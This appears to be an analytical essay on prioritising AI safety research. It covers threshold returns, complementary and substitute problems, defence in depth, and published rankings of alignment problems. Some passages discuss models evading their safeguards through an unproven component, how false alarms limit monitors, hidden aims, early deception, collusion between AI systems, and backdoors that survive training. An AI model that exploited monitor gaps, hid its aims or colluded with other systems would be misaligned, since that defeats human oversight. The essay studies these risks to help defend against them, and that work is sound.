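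If a company has already trained a suitable model and lets outsiders use it, a $2 million grant is enough to solve 5% of the first problem. That is $0.4 million per percentage point, just over a quarter of the cost per point on the second problem. Small funders and lone researchers should therefore look for problems where someone else has paid the fixed cost.

Starting a new field also takes a fixed amount of initial work, as with adaptation to extreme heat. According to saulius, part of that work is persuading people to care about a problem they have never heard of. The article calls this only a minor argument against new causes, but it recommends filling gaps in existing ones more often. In a podcast interview quoted below the article, MacAskill reasoned similarly that great-power war might matter as much as AI, but that people had already built the infrastructure for work on AI.

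### Concentrating effort

When all returns are concave, a funder can reach the best overall allocation by giving each dollar to whatever does the most good next. That rule fails here because a funder who placed 120 researchers one at a time would send them all to A and never start on C. Moorhouse likens this to a walker who always takes the steepest step up and gets stuck on a low peak.

It is better to compare whole programmes. If the funder has 40 people to place, sending them all to A does slightly more good than sending them all to C, but with 41 people C becomes the better choice. Splitting 120 people equally removes 0.66 points of risk, half of what they would remove if they all worked on C. Once about 160 people work on C, the next person does more good on A.

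Small errors in judgement also have larger consequences. Under concave returns, a slightly lower estimate of a project's value reduces its funding slightly. A funder near the borderline on C must choose between funding a programme of more than 40 people and funding nothing, so investigation before the decision is worth paying for.

Pooling helps funders who are too small to act alone. Two funders who can each support 40 researchers would together remove 0.28 points of risk by funding A, or 0.76 by funding C. Moorhouse points out that increasing returns can even justify gambling. A funder with 40 researchers who bet double or nothing on a fair coin and put any winnings into C would remove 0.38 points on average instead of 0.17. Pooling gives each funder the same average without the risk of losing everything.

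Money may not be enough to reach the scale required. Donny Feng notes that funding can move quickly between areas, while skilled people take time to train. A grant for 120 researchers to work on C achieves little in its first year if only 20 suitable people exist.

### What a lone researcher can do

A researcher who joins C alone removes 0.0002 points of risk. If 119 others also join, the same researcher removes about 0.011 points, twice as much as on A. Joining without assurance that the others will join is therefore worthwhile only if the chance that they do is above about 52%. If everyone thinks the chance is lower, they all stay away, even though they would all prefer to join together.

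A conditional commitment solves this. Moorhouse describes fundraising platforms that hold each contribution and return it if the project misses its target. Researchers could likewise pledge to work on C if enough others do, and on A otherwise. But a third party can't hold a career as easily as it can hold money, and people who wait years for the last pledge may miss the deadline. Without a formal scheme, people can still look for the option that others in their position would find obvious, such as the group that already has the most staff.

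The researcher might also be able to persuade the others to work on C. Moving 120 people from A to C would remove an extra 0.97 points, so a written plan or a striking early result is worth more than joining A if it has even a 0.6% chance of causing that move. The same defence failed for the vaccine, but it is more plausible for an obscure alignment question than for a pandemic that every government was watching. Someone who sees no such chance, no group to join and nobody to pledge with should not work on C for now.

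### How common thresholds are

80,000 Hours thinks problem areas usually have diminishing returns. It is unsure whether even very small areas are an exception, because the first people to work on a problem learn a lot about whether it deserves more work. It expects increasing returns to be more common within organisations. Ben Todd, one of its founders, has argued that a charity's fifth employee can easily achieve more than its fourth, since a larger staff can specialise and share fixed costs. Oesterheld (2017), in *Complications in evaluating neglectedness*, thinks many areas also go through an early period of increasing returns, in which the first $10,000 or so pays for organising and for projects that later look like poor choices.

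Feng goes further and thinks most real-life returns are S-shaped. Solar power attracts enormous investment, but Feng argues that more money still makes costs fall faster and makes earlier investment more valuable. The two views are partly compatible, because an S-shaped curve has diminishing returns for most of its length. On curve C, for example, returns diminish from the 80th person onwards.

Research groups may continue to have increasing returns for longer than companies do. *Is neglectedness a strong predictor of marginal impact* explains that a company with increasing returns can expand, cut its prices and take customers from its rivals until its returns stop increasing. A research institute in the same position would have to convince donors that its next million will achieve more than its last. It would be hard for the institute to find this out, and even harder to prove it.

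Whether research has increasing or diminishing returns can also depend on the choice of units. A commenter on that article cited evidence of diminishing returns, including a finding that doubling the number of transistors on a chip takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. The article's author replied that each researcher now adds about 58,000 times as many transistors a year. Returns diminish if progress is measured in doublings but increase if it is measured in transistors, and which measure matters depends only on the value of the extra transistors.

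A claimed threshold is suspect when the only evidence for it is a lack of results so far. With five researchers, neither C nor a hopeless problem would show results, and supporters of the hopeless one can always say that success needs a bigger budget. Moorhouse suggests estimating the largest share of the problem a project could reasonably solve, the effort that would take, and the chance that it works. The expected value per unit of effort is then the importance times the share times the chance, divided by the effort. If the 120 newcomers on C either solve the expected 66% or achieve nothing, their chance of success has to be at least 27% for C to beat A. A price quoted for a training run is good evidence about the effort required, but weak evidence about the chance of success. If nobody knows where the threshold lies, the uncertainty smooths the expected curve, as in the log-uniform model.

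MIRI's *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (2017) presents a bleaker version of the S-curve, with the chance of success on the vertical axis. In it, an invented security expert discusses a badly run company that wants to build trading drones. Good advice might improve the company's odds fivefold, from a million to one against to 200,000 to one against, but its chance of success would still be practically zero. The same improvement would raise a 15% chance of success to 47%. The expert also thinks a project to build a secure operating system needs at least three experienced security specialists with high authority, one of them a co-founder, so hiring one adviser would achieve nothing.

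If AI safety resembled the drone company, almost any single contribution would be worthless. Karnofsky argues in *Success without dignity* that humanity has a real chance of avoiding an AI takeover even if the field working to prevent one hardly grows. On that view, efforts that improve the odds are worth far more. Much of this disagreement is about how likely success already is, which the shape of the curve doesn't determine.

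### Proofs, monitors and standards

Although a proof with a missing step proves nothing, proving safety isn't a pure threshold problem, because researchers can prove something smaller, such as that a model can't switch off its own monitor, and reuse the methods later. How much a partial proof helps depends on what causes failures. Suppose a system has ten components and researchers prove nine of them safe. They have removed 90% of the danger if failures occur at random, but may have removed almost none if a model searches for a way around its safeguards, because it can use the tenth component. MIRI's expert makes the same point about software, where everything an attacker can reach has to be robust. Developers can lower this threshold by building a system that does less and so has fewer parts to prove safe.

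Partial progress on a monitoring tool can be useful. A tool that catches only 10% of harmful actions still has a 65% chance of catching at least one of ten independent attempts. But false alarms can create a threshold. If a company's AI agents take a million actions a day, the monitor wrongly flags 1% of them, and staff can check 200 of the resulting 10,000 alerts, they will see only 2% of the genuine alerts. Halving the false-alarm rate raises that share to 4%, whereas a later halving, from 0.04% to 0.02%, raises it from 50% to 100%. The early improvements therefore achieve little unless the team goes on to make the later ones.

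The value of a security standard depends most on what other developers do. If five developers have equally dangerous models and a thief needs only one copy, the thief will choose the least protected company, so the first four adoptions may not prevent any thefts. Feng cites AI safety laws as an example of rules that become more valuable as adoption spreads. Partial adoption may still be worthwhile. If one company's model is far more dangerous than the rest, protecting it helps immediately. Less determined thieves may give up at the first obstacle, and early adopters train auditors and pay for tools that make adoption cheaper for the next company.

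A standard probably has the clearest threshold of the three, at least against capable thieves, but it disadvantages whichever company adopts it first. MIRI's expert estimates that building a new kind of system securely takes at least two more years or 50% more time, whichever is less, and a company that accepts this delay alone may lose its market to a careless rival. An agreement that takes effect only when all five companies sign would remove that disadvantage. A law would too, but it has its own threshold, since it needs a majority to pass.

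## Problems that depend on or replace one another

Progress on one problem can be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on progress on others, and scoring each problem alone misses this. For example, one company's adoption of a security standard achieves nothing by itself if the standard protects nobody until every company adopts it. Problems are complements if their solutions are worth more together, and substitutes if solving one makes another less necessary.

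Suppose three lines of research have a 90%, 90% and 10% chance of succeeding in time, independently of one another. If safety requires all three, the chance of success is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 8.1%. If any one is enough, safety fails only when all three fail, so the chance of success is 1 − 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9, or 99.1%.

| | Safety requires all three | Any one is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success now | 0.081 | 0.991 |
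| Gain from ten more points on the weakest | 0.081 | 0.001 |
| Gain from ten more points on a strong one | 0.009 | 0.009 |

In the first case, where safety requires every line to succeed, the weakest line is nine times as good a choice as a strong one, because a gain on one line is multiplied by the other lines' chances of success. In the second, where one success is enough, the weakest line is only a ninth as good a choice, because the gain is multiplied by the others' chances of failure. An analyst therefore can't score a line's importance without knowing how the lines fit together.

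A ten-point improvement may also take more work on one part than on another. If safety requires all three parts, the weakest is still the best choice unless improving it takes more than nine times as much work. That is possible, since parts are often weak because they are hard.

### Weakest links, best shots and O-rings

Economists faced the same issue with public goods, which benefit everyone whether or not they helped to pay. They usually assumed that contributions add up. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, described two other rules. The total supply equals the smallest contribution under the weakest-link rule and the largest under the best-shot rule. If three groups contribute 10, 10 and 2 units, the supply is 22 by addition, 2 by the weakest-link rule and 10 by the best-shot rule.

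The rule also affects how much people contribute. Under the weakest-link rule, the smallest contribution sets the supply, so a group that holds back lowers the supply for itself too, and nobody can make up the difference. Under the best-shot rule, only the largest contribution counts, so each group can hope that another will do the work. Hirshleifer showed that the shortfall in supply is milder under the weakest-link rule than when contributions are added together, and worse under the best-shot rule. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) reports experiments that strongly confirmed this prediction. People are therefore most likely to neglect problems that need a research breakthrough anyone could use.

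In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993), the parts multiply. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of components and exploded because one of them, the O-rings, malfunctioned in the cold. Leaving out capital, the expected output of a process with n tasks is

nB × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where B is output per worker if everything goes perfectly, and each q is the share of the product's value that one worker is expected to preserve. Unlike the weakest-link rule, this formula gives some credit for improving a part that is already strong. But it doesn't allow quantity to replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't stand in for a good one.

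In the O-ring model, a better worker on one task raises the value of a better worker on every other task. Firms with excellent staff therefore bid most for an excellent newcomer, and the best workers end up together. The same reasoning applies to a researcher who could raise one part of a safety plan from a 50% to a 70% chance of working. This adds 16 percentage points to the plan's chance of success if its two other parts each have a 90% chance of working, but only 5 if they each have a 50% chance.

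### Applications to AI safety

Several authors have sorted the parts of AI safety by these rules. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) treats safety standards as a joint effort in which contributions add up. It treats basic safety and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development in one country can endanger all the others. It classes breakthroughs in robustness or formal verification (proving mathematically that a system meets its specification) as best-shot problems, and suggests concentrating resources on them.

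AI Impacts (2016) also classed the technical side of alignment as a best-shot problem, comparable to asteroid defence, in a scenario where governments lead AI development. It expected governments to make a substantial attempt if they weren't racing one another, because one country might gain enough to justify paying for the work alone. This more hopeful view and Hirshleifer's result can both be right, because whether a country will pay alone depends on the cost. Suppose a solution would be worth 3 units to each of five countries. One country would pay for it if it cost 2, but none would do so alone if it cost 4, even though together they would gain 15.

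A problem can also change type. Finding a verification method is a best-shot problem, but if any developer could cause a catastrophe, getting every developer to use the method is a weakest-link problem. *Safety and performance with competing managers* models this second stage by multiplying the developers' probabilities of avoiding disaster, since everyone is safe only if all developers avoid it. A developer that buys s units of safety avoids disaster with probability s/(1 + s). If a careful developer has bought 9 units and a careless one has bought 1, the chance that everyone is safe is 90% × 50%, or 45%. Giving one more unit to the careless developer raises that chance to 60%, while giving it to the careful one raises the chance only to 45.5%.

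This work is theory and classification, and none of it measures how AI safety efforts combine in practice. It is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask about a problem than for scoring it.

### Starting with the hardest part

If a plan needs every part, work on the easy parts is wasted when a hard part turns out to be impossible. Teller (2016), in *Tackle the Monkey First*, compares such a plan to teaching a monkey to recite Shakespeare on a pedestal. People are tempted to build the pedestal first, to have something to show the boss.

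*Focus on the Hardest Part First* also advises alignment researchers to start with the hardest part of a problem. Suppose a research agenda will solve alignment if it solves A, B and C, and nobody knows how to approach C. If C is impossible, the agenda will fail even if researchers solve A, which is tempting to work on because it gives quick feedback and a constant sense of progress. The post makes an exception for work on A that would help solve C or show how hard C is.

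Operations researchers have a more exact rule for someone who tries the parts one at a time and stops once the outcome is settled. Ünlüyurt (2025) explains in *Sequential testing problem* that if the plan needs every part, the average cost is lowest when the parts are tried in order from the lowest to the highest ratio of cost to chance of failure. If one part is enough, the order follows the ratio of cost to chance of success instead. Three researchers found the first rule independently in the 1960s, according to *Time-critical testing and search problems* (2021).

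To derive the first rule, let c be a part's cost, p its chance of success and q its chance of failure. Trying part 1 before part 2 costs c₁ + p₁c₂ on average, since part 2 is worth trying only if part 1 succeeds. The opposite order costs c₂ + p₂c₁. Part 1 should go first when c₁ + p₁c₂ is smaller, which simplifies to c₁/q₁ < c₂/q₂.

Here are the three lines of research again, with invented durations.

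| Part | Years needed | Chance of success | Years ÷ chance of failure | Years ÷ chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 90% | 10 | 1.1 |
| B | 4 | 90% | 40 | 4.4 |
| C | 5 | 10% | 5.6 | 50 |

If the plan needs all three, the team should start with C, then do A and B. It will learn after 5.5 years on average whether the plan works, compared with 8.7 years in the order A, B, C. If one part is enough, the order A, B, C takes 1.5 years on average, and starting with C takes 6.3.

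"Hardest first" only approximates this rule. If C took 10 years instead of 5, the team should start with A, because A would then have the higher chance of ruling out the plan per year of work. In *Research as a stochastic decision process*, Steinhardt (2018) similarly recommends ordering tasks by how informative they are per unit of time. On that view, spending a month looking for a reason C can't be solved is better than spending five years trying to solve it.

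The rule saves time, but the plan has an 8.1% chance of working whatever order the team tackles the parts in. The years saved help only if the team can use them on another plan. When the deadline is too close for that, separate teams should work on all the parts at once.

Commenters on *Focus on the Hardest Part First* doubted that alignment has this structure. One asked whether the whole problem is solvable, and whether researchers could get most of the value without solving the hardest part. Solutions to A and B might also combine with something other than C. The commenter's example of C was the principal–agent problem of getting an agent to act faithfully for whoever it represents. Much of the world economy goes towards limiting the damage from that problem, which suggests that a full solution is impossible or extremely hard.

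The post's author replied that this C was nearly the whole of alignment, so the example hadn't divided up the problem. The author also argued that deploying a powerful AI with alignment 90% solved would still kill everyone. The commenter suspected that the underlying disagreement was about whether a single self-improving system will take control of the future. A partial solution may be worthless if one does, but could prevent a lot of harm if many systems limit one another.

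Ünlüyurt also gives a rule for cases in between. If any two of the three parts were enough, the team should start with A, because A is among the first two in both orders. It should then try B if A succeeded and C if A failed. So if a researcher is unsure whether a plan needs its hardest part, they have some reason to begin with a quick part that would be useful either way.

### Layers of defence

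The opposing view is that no single solution has to be complete. Defence in depth means layering safeguards so that one catches what another misses. Hendrycks and Mazeika describe four such layers: robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, which covers risks from the institutions and society around AI.

If layers fail independently, the chance that all of them fail is the product of their separate chances of failure. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, by Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, treats prevention, response and resilience as three layers. *Defense in depth* notes in its summary of that paper that halving the chance that a threat gets past any one layer halves the total risk, however strong that layer already is. A funder should therefore strengthen the layer whose chance of failure is cheapest to halve. Halving requires a cut of 5 percentage points for a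 layer that fails 10% of the time and 45 for one that fails 90% of the time.

The weak point in the case for combining alignment techniques is the assumption that they fail independently. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten techniques that each fail 10% of the time. If the failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If the techniques always fail together, the risk stays at 10%, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

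Most real cases lie in between. Suppose there is a 2% chance of a condition that defeats every layer, such as a model that hides its aims too well for any test to detect them. Without that condition, the layers fail independently, at whatever rate makes each layer's overall failure rate 10%.

| Number of layers | Risk if failures are independent | Risk with a 2% shared cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
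| 2 | 1% | 2.7% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.05% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 2.00% |

With three layers, the shared cause makes the risk twenty times what the independent calculation gives. Adding a fourth layer of the same kind lowers the risk only from 2.05% to 2.00%. Adding a much less reliable layer instead, which fails half the time but for unrelated reasons, would lower it to 1.03%. Dung and Mai therefore advise researchers to favour techniques that fail in different conditions, often even over more reliable ones.

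There is some evidence that real techniques fail together. Dung and Mai cite an experiment in which three standard methods, including RLHF and training against adversarial inputs, did not remove a backdoor that made a model misbehave whenever a certain trigger appeared. To look for other shared weaknesses, they compared seven techniques against seven conditions that might make them fail. The conditions include early deception, collusion between AI systems, sudden jumps in ability, tasks that are as hard to check as to do, and alignment training that generalises dangerously to new situations.

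RLHF is vulnerable to five of the seven failure modes. The related methods of weak-to-strong training and RLAIF, which replaces human feedback with feedback from another AI, are vulnerable to the same five and to collusion. Representation engineering, which finds and alters the internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty, is vulnerable only to early deception and dangerous generalisation. Scientist AI is a proposed system that explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals. Its main weakness is that it would probably be less capable, so developers might not use it.

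The table below uses their ratings to count the conditions that could defeat every technique in a combination.

| Combination | Conditions that could defeat all of it |
|---|---|
| RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training | 5 |
| Debate and representation engineering | 1 (dangerous generalisation) |
| Representation engineering and Scientist AI | 0 |

Dung and Mai recommend more research on combining debate with representation engineering. In one passage they say that representation engineering isn't vulnerable to dangerous generalisation, but in their ratings and detailed discussion they treat it as vulnerable, so the two techniques still share that weakness. The last pair, Scientist AI and representation engineering, appear to share no weakness. But if developers rejected Scientist AI as too costly, only representation engineering would remain, and early deception could defeat it. Nobody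 knows yet whether the techniques in either pair can work together in one system.

These ratings are the judgements of two people, who call their analysis exploratory. The ratings record only whether a condition might defeat a technique, not how often it would. Two techniques exposed to the same condition won't always fail together, so the counts are better for spotting an obvious gap than for estimating risk.

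The two views can both be right about different parts of the problem. Safety may require preventing every serious failure, but any one of several layers may be enough to prevent a given failure. Suppose a developer has one defence against deception that works half the time and two against collusion that each work 80% of the time, all independent of one another. The chance of stopping both failures is 0.5 × 0.96, or 48%. Adding a third, equally good defence against collusion raises that to just under 50%, while adding a second, equally good defence against deception raises it to 72%. A developer can then follow the advice to start with the hardest part when choosing which failure to work on, and use defence in depth when choosing techniques against it.

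### What crowding elsewhere does to a score

Suppose a method for removing hidden aims is useful only if someone can detect them. If new researchers raise the chance of successful detection from 30% to 60%, then improving the removal method's chance of success by ten percentage points adds 6 points to the chance of overall success instead of 3. The marginal value of work on removal has doubled, although its neglectedness is unchanged because nobody has joined or left that work.

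Now suppose other researchers are trying to train models so that hidden aims never form, which would make detection unnecessary. If their chance of success rises from 30% to 60%, the value of a ten-point increase in detection's chance of success falls from 7 points to 4, again with no change in the number of people working on detection. The value of work on a problem therefore rises when more people work on its complements and falls when more people work on its substitutes.

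This effect usually belongs in importance, because it changes the value of a solution. An analyst could instead count people working on a close substitute as part of the effort on the problem, but doing both would count the effect twice.

The same reasoning applies to work that companies or AI systems will do later. If companies will probably solve a problem, its complements become more attractive to work on. Suppose commercial work raises the chance that models follow instructions from 50% to 95%, and safety also requires that models have no hidden aims. A given increase in the chance that models have no hidden aims then becomes 1.9 times as valuable. Automated research on questions with clearly scorable answers would likewise raise the value of work on the questions in the same plan that rely heavily on judgement.

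The people already working on a problem can also change how much they do when others join them. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models a company that provides an AI model and firms that build products on it. In that model, the two kinds of safety investment are partial substitutes: when the provider invests more, the firms invest less, though total investment doesn't fall. Someone who persuaded the provider to spend more would overstate the effect if they counted all of the new spending as a gain.

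### Scoring a bundle

The remedy is to score a plan first and then ask what each project adds to it. This requires a list of parts that would together be enough for the plan to succeed. In the comments on *Focus on the Hardest Part First*, its author recommends trimming the list until every remaining part is necessary. Better still, he or she suggests, is to draw a tree and split large tasks until someone can see how to do each one. An analyst who wants to include backups should also mark which branches are alternatives.

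Suppose developers have to detect a model's hidden aims, then either retrain the model to remove them or restrict it so that it can't act on them. The chance that each method is ready in time is 40% for detection, 20% for retraining and 50% for restriction. The chance that at least one of retraining and restriction is ready is 1 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 60%, so the plan has a 24% chance of success. Three programmes of equal cost would each improve one method.

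| Programme | Points added to its own method | Points added to the plan |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining | 10 | 2.0 |
| Restriction | 8 | 2.6 |
| Detection | 5 | 3.0 |

Ranking the programmes by progress on their own methods gives the exact reverse of ranking them by how much they contribute to the plan. Multiplying the last column by the value of a successful plan gives each programme's value in the same units as any other ITN estimate.

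Programmes also affect one another. Detection and restriction are complements, so funding both adds 5.9 points, slightly more than the 5.6 points from adding up their separate gains. Funding both retraining and restriction adds 4.2 points, less than the 4.6 points from adding up theirs. These differences would grow with larger programmes. A funder choosing several programmes should compare combinations instead of taking the top items from a list.

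If several parts of a plan could fail for the same reason, the analyst can estimate the plan's chance of success with and without that shared cause, then average the two estimates, weighted by how likely each case is. Assuming the parts are independent would make plans with many necessary parts look too weak and plans with many backups look too safe. For example, a plan that needs ten parts, each with a 90% chance of working, has about a 35% chance of success if the parts are independent but a 90% chance if they all succeed or fail together.

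Spreading money evenly across several plans can be a mistake. Suppose that either of two independent agendas would be enough, that each needs three parts to succeed, and that each part has a 30% chance. A funder can raise the chance for any three parts to 80%. Improving all three parts of one agenda gives a 53% chance that at least one agenda succeeds, while improving two parts of one and one part of the other gives 25%. The first improvements to an agenda add little on their own, but they make later improvements to the same agenda more valuable.

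*Intermediate Goods, Weak Links, and Superstars* describes an economy with a similar structure. Inputs are complements, so trouble anywhere in a production chain can cut output sharply. But consumers can easily replace one final product with another, so total output depends disproportionately on the most productive sectors. An alignment funder who wants insurance against a failed agenda should generally look for a second agenda with a good chance of being completed, preferably one that doesn't rely on the same doubtful assumption.

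Few people can draw such a tree for the whole field. Twenty projects make 190 pairs, though most probably interact too little to matter. An analyst can first score each project separately, then ask which other problems must be solved before each promising project is useful, and which solutions would make it unnecessary. Only projects with a strong dependency or a strong substitute need to be rescored together with the related problems.

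## Published rankings of alignment problems

A researcher who wants to score alignment problems can start from published ratings. In 2020, Critch rated ten research areas from 0 to 10. In 2022, Hendrycks and Mazeika gave twelve problems one to three dots each for importance, tractability and neglectedness. In *Expert Survey* (2025), O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues asked specialists to rate 105 areas on a five-point scale.

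| | 2020 | 2022 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items rated | 10 areas | 12 problems | 105 areas |
| Raters | 1 | 2 | 53 |
| Harm in question | Extinction or as bad | Extinction or as bad | Over 100 deaths or $10 billion |
| Scores | Helpfulness, educational value, neglect | Importance, neglectedness, tractability | Importance, tractability |

### Critch's ten areas

Critch's helpfulness score accounts for how anyone is likely to use a research area's results, including people with no interest in safety. An area can therefore score badly because companies will use its results to do risky things sooner. Educational value is how much a researcher worried about extinction would learn from working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks the world needs. Critch does not score tractability, and calls the numbers entirely subjective.

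| Area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect in 2015 | Neglect in 2020 | Neglect in 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness to new conditions | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Preference learning | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Multi-agent reinforcement learning | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Agent foundations | 3 | 8 | 9 | 8 | 7 |
| Minimising side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Human–robot interaction | 6 | 7 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
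| Fairness | 6 | 5 | 7 | 3 | 2 |
| Computational social choice | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Interpretability | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
| Accountability | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Computational social choice is the study of algorithms, such as voting rules, for making group decisions. Accountability research makes it easier to hold people responsible for what their AI systems do.

These two areas score well because of how Critch expects technical work to reduce the risk of extinction. Alignment research mostly concerns one AI system serving one person, whereas Critch expects the hardest dangers to come from interactions among many systems and institutions. He also expects governments and the public to eventually demand that companies control those dangers. A company can easily dismiss such a demand as impossible if the necessary method is ten years away, but less easily if it is one year away or already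 exists. On this view, computer scientists can help most by working out which demands are coming and starting early on the methods needed to meet them.

Critch gives robustness 1/10 because he expects progress on it mainly to bring products to market sooner, since companies need reliable systems before they can sell them. Preference learning, which includes RLHF, also gets 1/10 because he expects it mostly to help companies predict what consumers will buy or click on. He argues that better alignment methods in general speed up the release of powerful systems and leave less time to negotiate treaties about them.

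If companies will do the work anyway, an extra researcher adds little. That is a reason for a low neglect score but not for a low helpfulness score, because a solution that is certain to arrive can still be extremely helpful. The low helpfulness score depends on a separate claim that faster deployment does enough harm to cancel most of the benefit, and that claim drew most of the criticism.

### The replies

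One commenter asked what a company does with extra reliability. Suppose it releases a system as soon as reliability reaches 4 units, and reliability grows by 1 unit a year. Doubling that growth brings the release forward from year 4 to year 2, but the released system is no more reliable than before. This is roughly Critch's view. The commenter thought companies weigh several qualities together. Suppose instead that the company waits until reliability and speed add up to 12 units, and speed grows by 2 units a year. Doubling the growth of reliability then brings the release forward only from year 4 to year 3, and raises reliability at release from 4 units to 6.

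Critch answered that reliability dominates real deployment decisions, so treating it as the only factor is about right. The cheating rates that Gray Swan measured in 2026 varied widely, which is some evidence against an industry-wide standard, though each company could still have a fixed standard of its own.

The same commenter thought that Critch had left out the main argument for alignment research, which is that developers who can control what their systems try to do are less likely to release systems that pursue something nobody wants. Critch mentioned two less direct uses, as a metaphor for governing AI's effects on the world and as a way to build powerful systems that would police other AI.

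Critics can also accept Critch's theory but dispute the scores. Most public demands will be for properties that people can name but not define exactly, such as fairness or honesty. To meet a demand for fairness, a developer has to train a system on people's judgements of what counts as fair, then make sure it stays fair in new situations. The first task is close to preference learning and the second is robustness. The two areas with the lowest scores would then be among the most useful for meeting the demands Critch wants researchers to prepare for.

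Another commenter doubted that public demands are a good guide at all, because regulation often protects established companies or comes from people who don't understand what they are regulating. Critch agreed that researchers should work only on legitimate demands, but still thought it valuable that governments had begun to regulate how companies use data.

Much of the dispute is about which danger is larger. One reviewer of the ratings, who also thought companies had strong incentives to align their systems, put the chance of an existential failure of alignment at about 10% if nobody made a special effort to prevent it. The reviewer was more optimistic about governance than Critch, who thought catastrophe was most likely to come from failures other than misalignment between a system and its users or creators. Two people with those beliefs would score preference learning differently even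 if they agreed about what companies will do.

### How the forecasts have fared

Among the areas with high helpfulness scores, Critch forecast the largest fall in neglect for interpretability, from 6/10 to 2/10 by 2030, because companies would find that understanding their models speeds up development. This matters to anyone choosing a career, because if we multiply helpfulness by neglect, which Critch doesn't do, interpretability ranks second of the ten areas in 2020 but joint fifth in 2030.

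A steady fall would have brought the score to about 4 in 2025. The counts of papers and staff show that interpretability has become crowded. AI companies, especially Anthropic, took it up, as Critch expected.

But Critch's neglect score measures progress relative to need, and the evidence on that is weaker. The specialists who answered the 2025 survey gave the highest possible importance score to understanding how language models reason, but only a middling score for tractability. Critch was probably right about the number of researchers, but it is harder to say whether they have made enough progress to justify a neglect score of 4.

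Preference learning has followed the forecast more closely. Between 2022 and mid-2024, three leading companies published more safety papers on training with human feedback than on any other area. Critch also warned in 2020 that preference learning might take off in the following decades, much as deep learning had in the 2010s. The success of chatbots supports this warning, but it doesn't support the claim that the research did little for safety. Whether that claim is true depends on how much sooner powerful AI will arrive because of the research, and Christiano and the critics of RLHF disagree about that.

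Critch's forecast that agent foundations would become slightly less neglected, with its neglect score falling from 8 to 7, looks wrong so far. Critch estimated that about half of the world's progress in the area came from MIRI, which has since switched to advocacy, and the number of conference papers on the topic has barely grown.

Critch forecast that multi-agent reinforcement learning, which trains several AI systems together by trial and error, would no longer be neglected by 2030. Companies had published almost nothing on multi-agent safety by 2024, but that doesn't refute the forecast, which was about progress in training agents to interact. Critch didn't expect the field to become more concerned with society.

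### One to three dots

Hendrycks and Mazeika chose problems that researchers can study through experiments without making models more capable in general, which excludes pure theory and policy. Hendrycks and a co-author explain each rating in an overview. They judge importance by the number and severity of the dangers a solution would reduce. They judge neglectedness by the number of researchers and citations and the amount of funding, and tractability by whether there are ready-made tasks, recent progress and easy results that nobody has obtained yet.

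| Problem | Importance | Neglectedness | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine learning for cyberdefence | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Honest AI | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Power aversion | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Trojans (behaviour hidden behind a trigger) | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Cooperative AI | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Value clarification | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Adversarial robustness | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Transparency | 3 | 1 | 1 |

Cyberdefence was the only problem with three dots for tractability, because it applies existing methods and may not need new fundamental research. Value clarification means building AI that can do moral philosophy. Nobody was working on it, and the overview calls it "a challenging problem".

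Nine of the twelve problems have three dots for importance and none has one, so the order depends almost entirely on the other two columns. This is partly because people who compile such lists leave out problems they consider unimportant. A three-dot scale is also too coarse to show whether one problem matters ten times as much as another.

The ratings also don't account for whether anyone would use a solution. Power aversion, or training models not to gain more power than they need, has three dots for importance, yet the overview lists the objection that no army would want a model with this restraint unless other countries accepted it too. In the chain of estimates used for problem A, a low chance of adoption would directly reduce importance.

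Hendrycks and Mazeika expected their ratings to change, and some of them should have by now. The overview predicted that honest AI would soon become less neglected, because it is easy to interest machine-learning researchers in models that report what they believe. By 2025, somewhere between 80 and 290 people were working on detecting deception or testing for it. That is a broader topic than honest AI, but honest AI's rating of three dots for neglectedness now looks too high.

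Cooperative AI had one dot for tractability because experiments with several agents acting over many steps were especially hard to do well. Researchers can now run such experiments on a large scale with language models, as Vaid did in 2026 with more than 20,000 agents, so a second dot would be reasonable. The case for changing value clarification's single dot is weaker, because models were still worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments in METR's recent tests.

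### A survey of specialists

O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers, mainly authors of papers they had chosen as examples of each area. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 of them replied. Each respondent picked the fields they knew and could skip any area within them. Together, the respondents produced 546 assessments, about five per area.

Respondents rated their agreement with two statements from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree"). The importance statement was that resolving the area's core challenges and implementing the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI. The tractability statement was that about $10 million more over two years would bring significant, measurable advances. O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a "promise" score with a maximum of 25.

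| Area | Importance (raters) | Tractability (raters) | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
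| Testing cyber abilities | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 (16) | 4.25 (16) | 18.59 |

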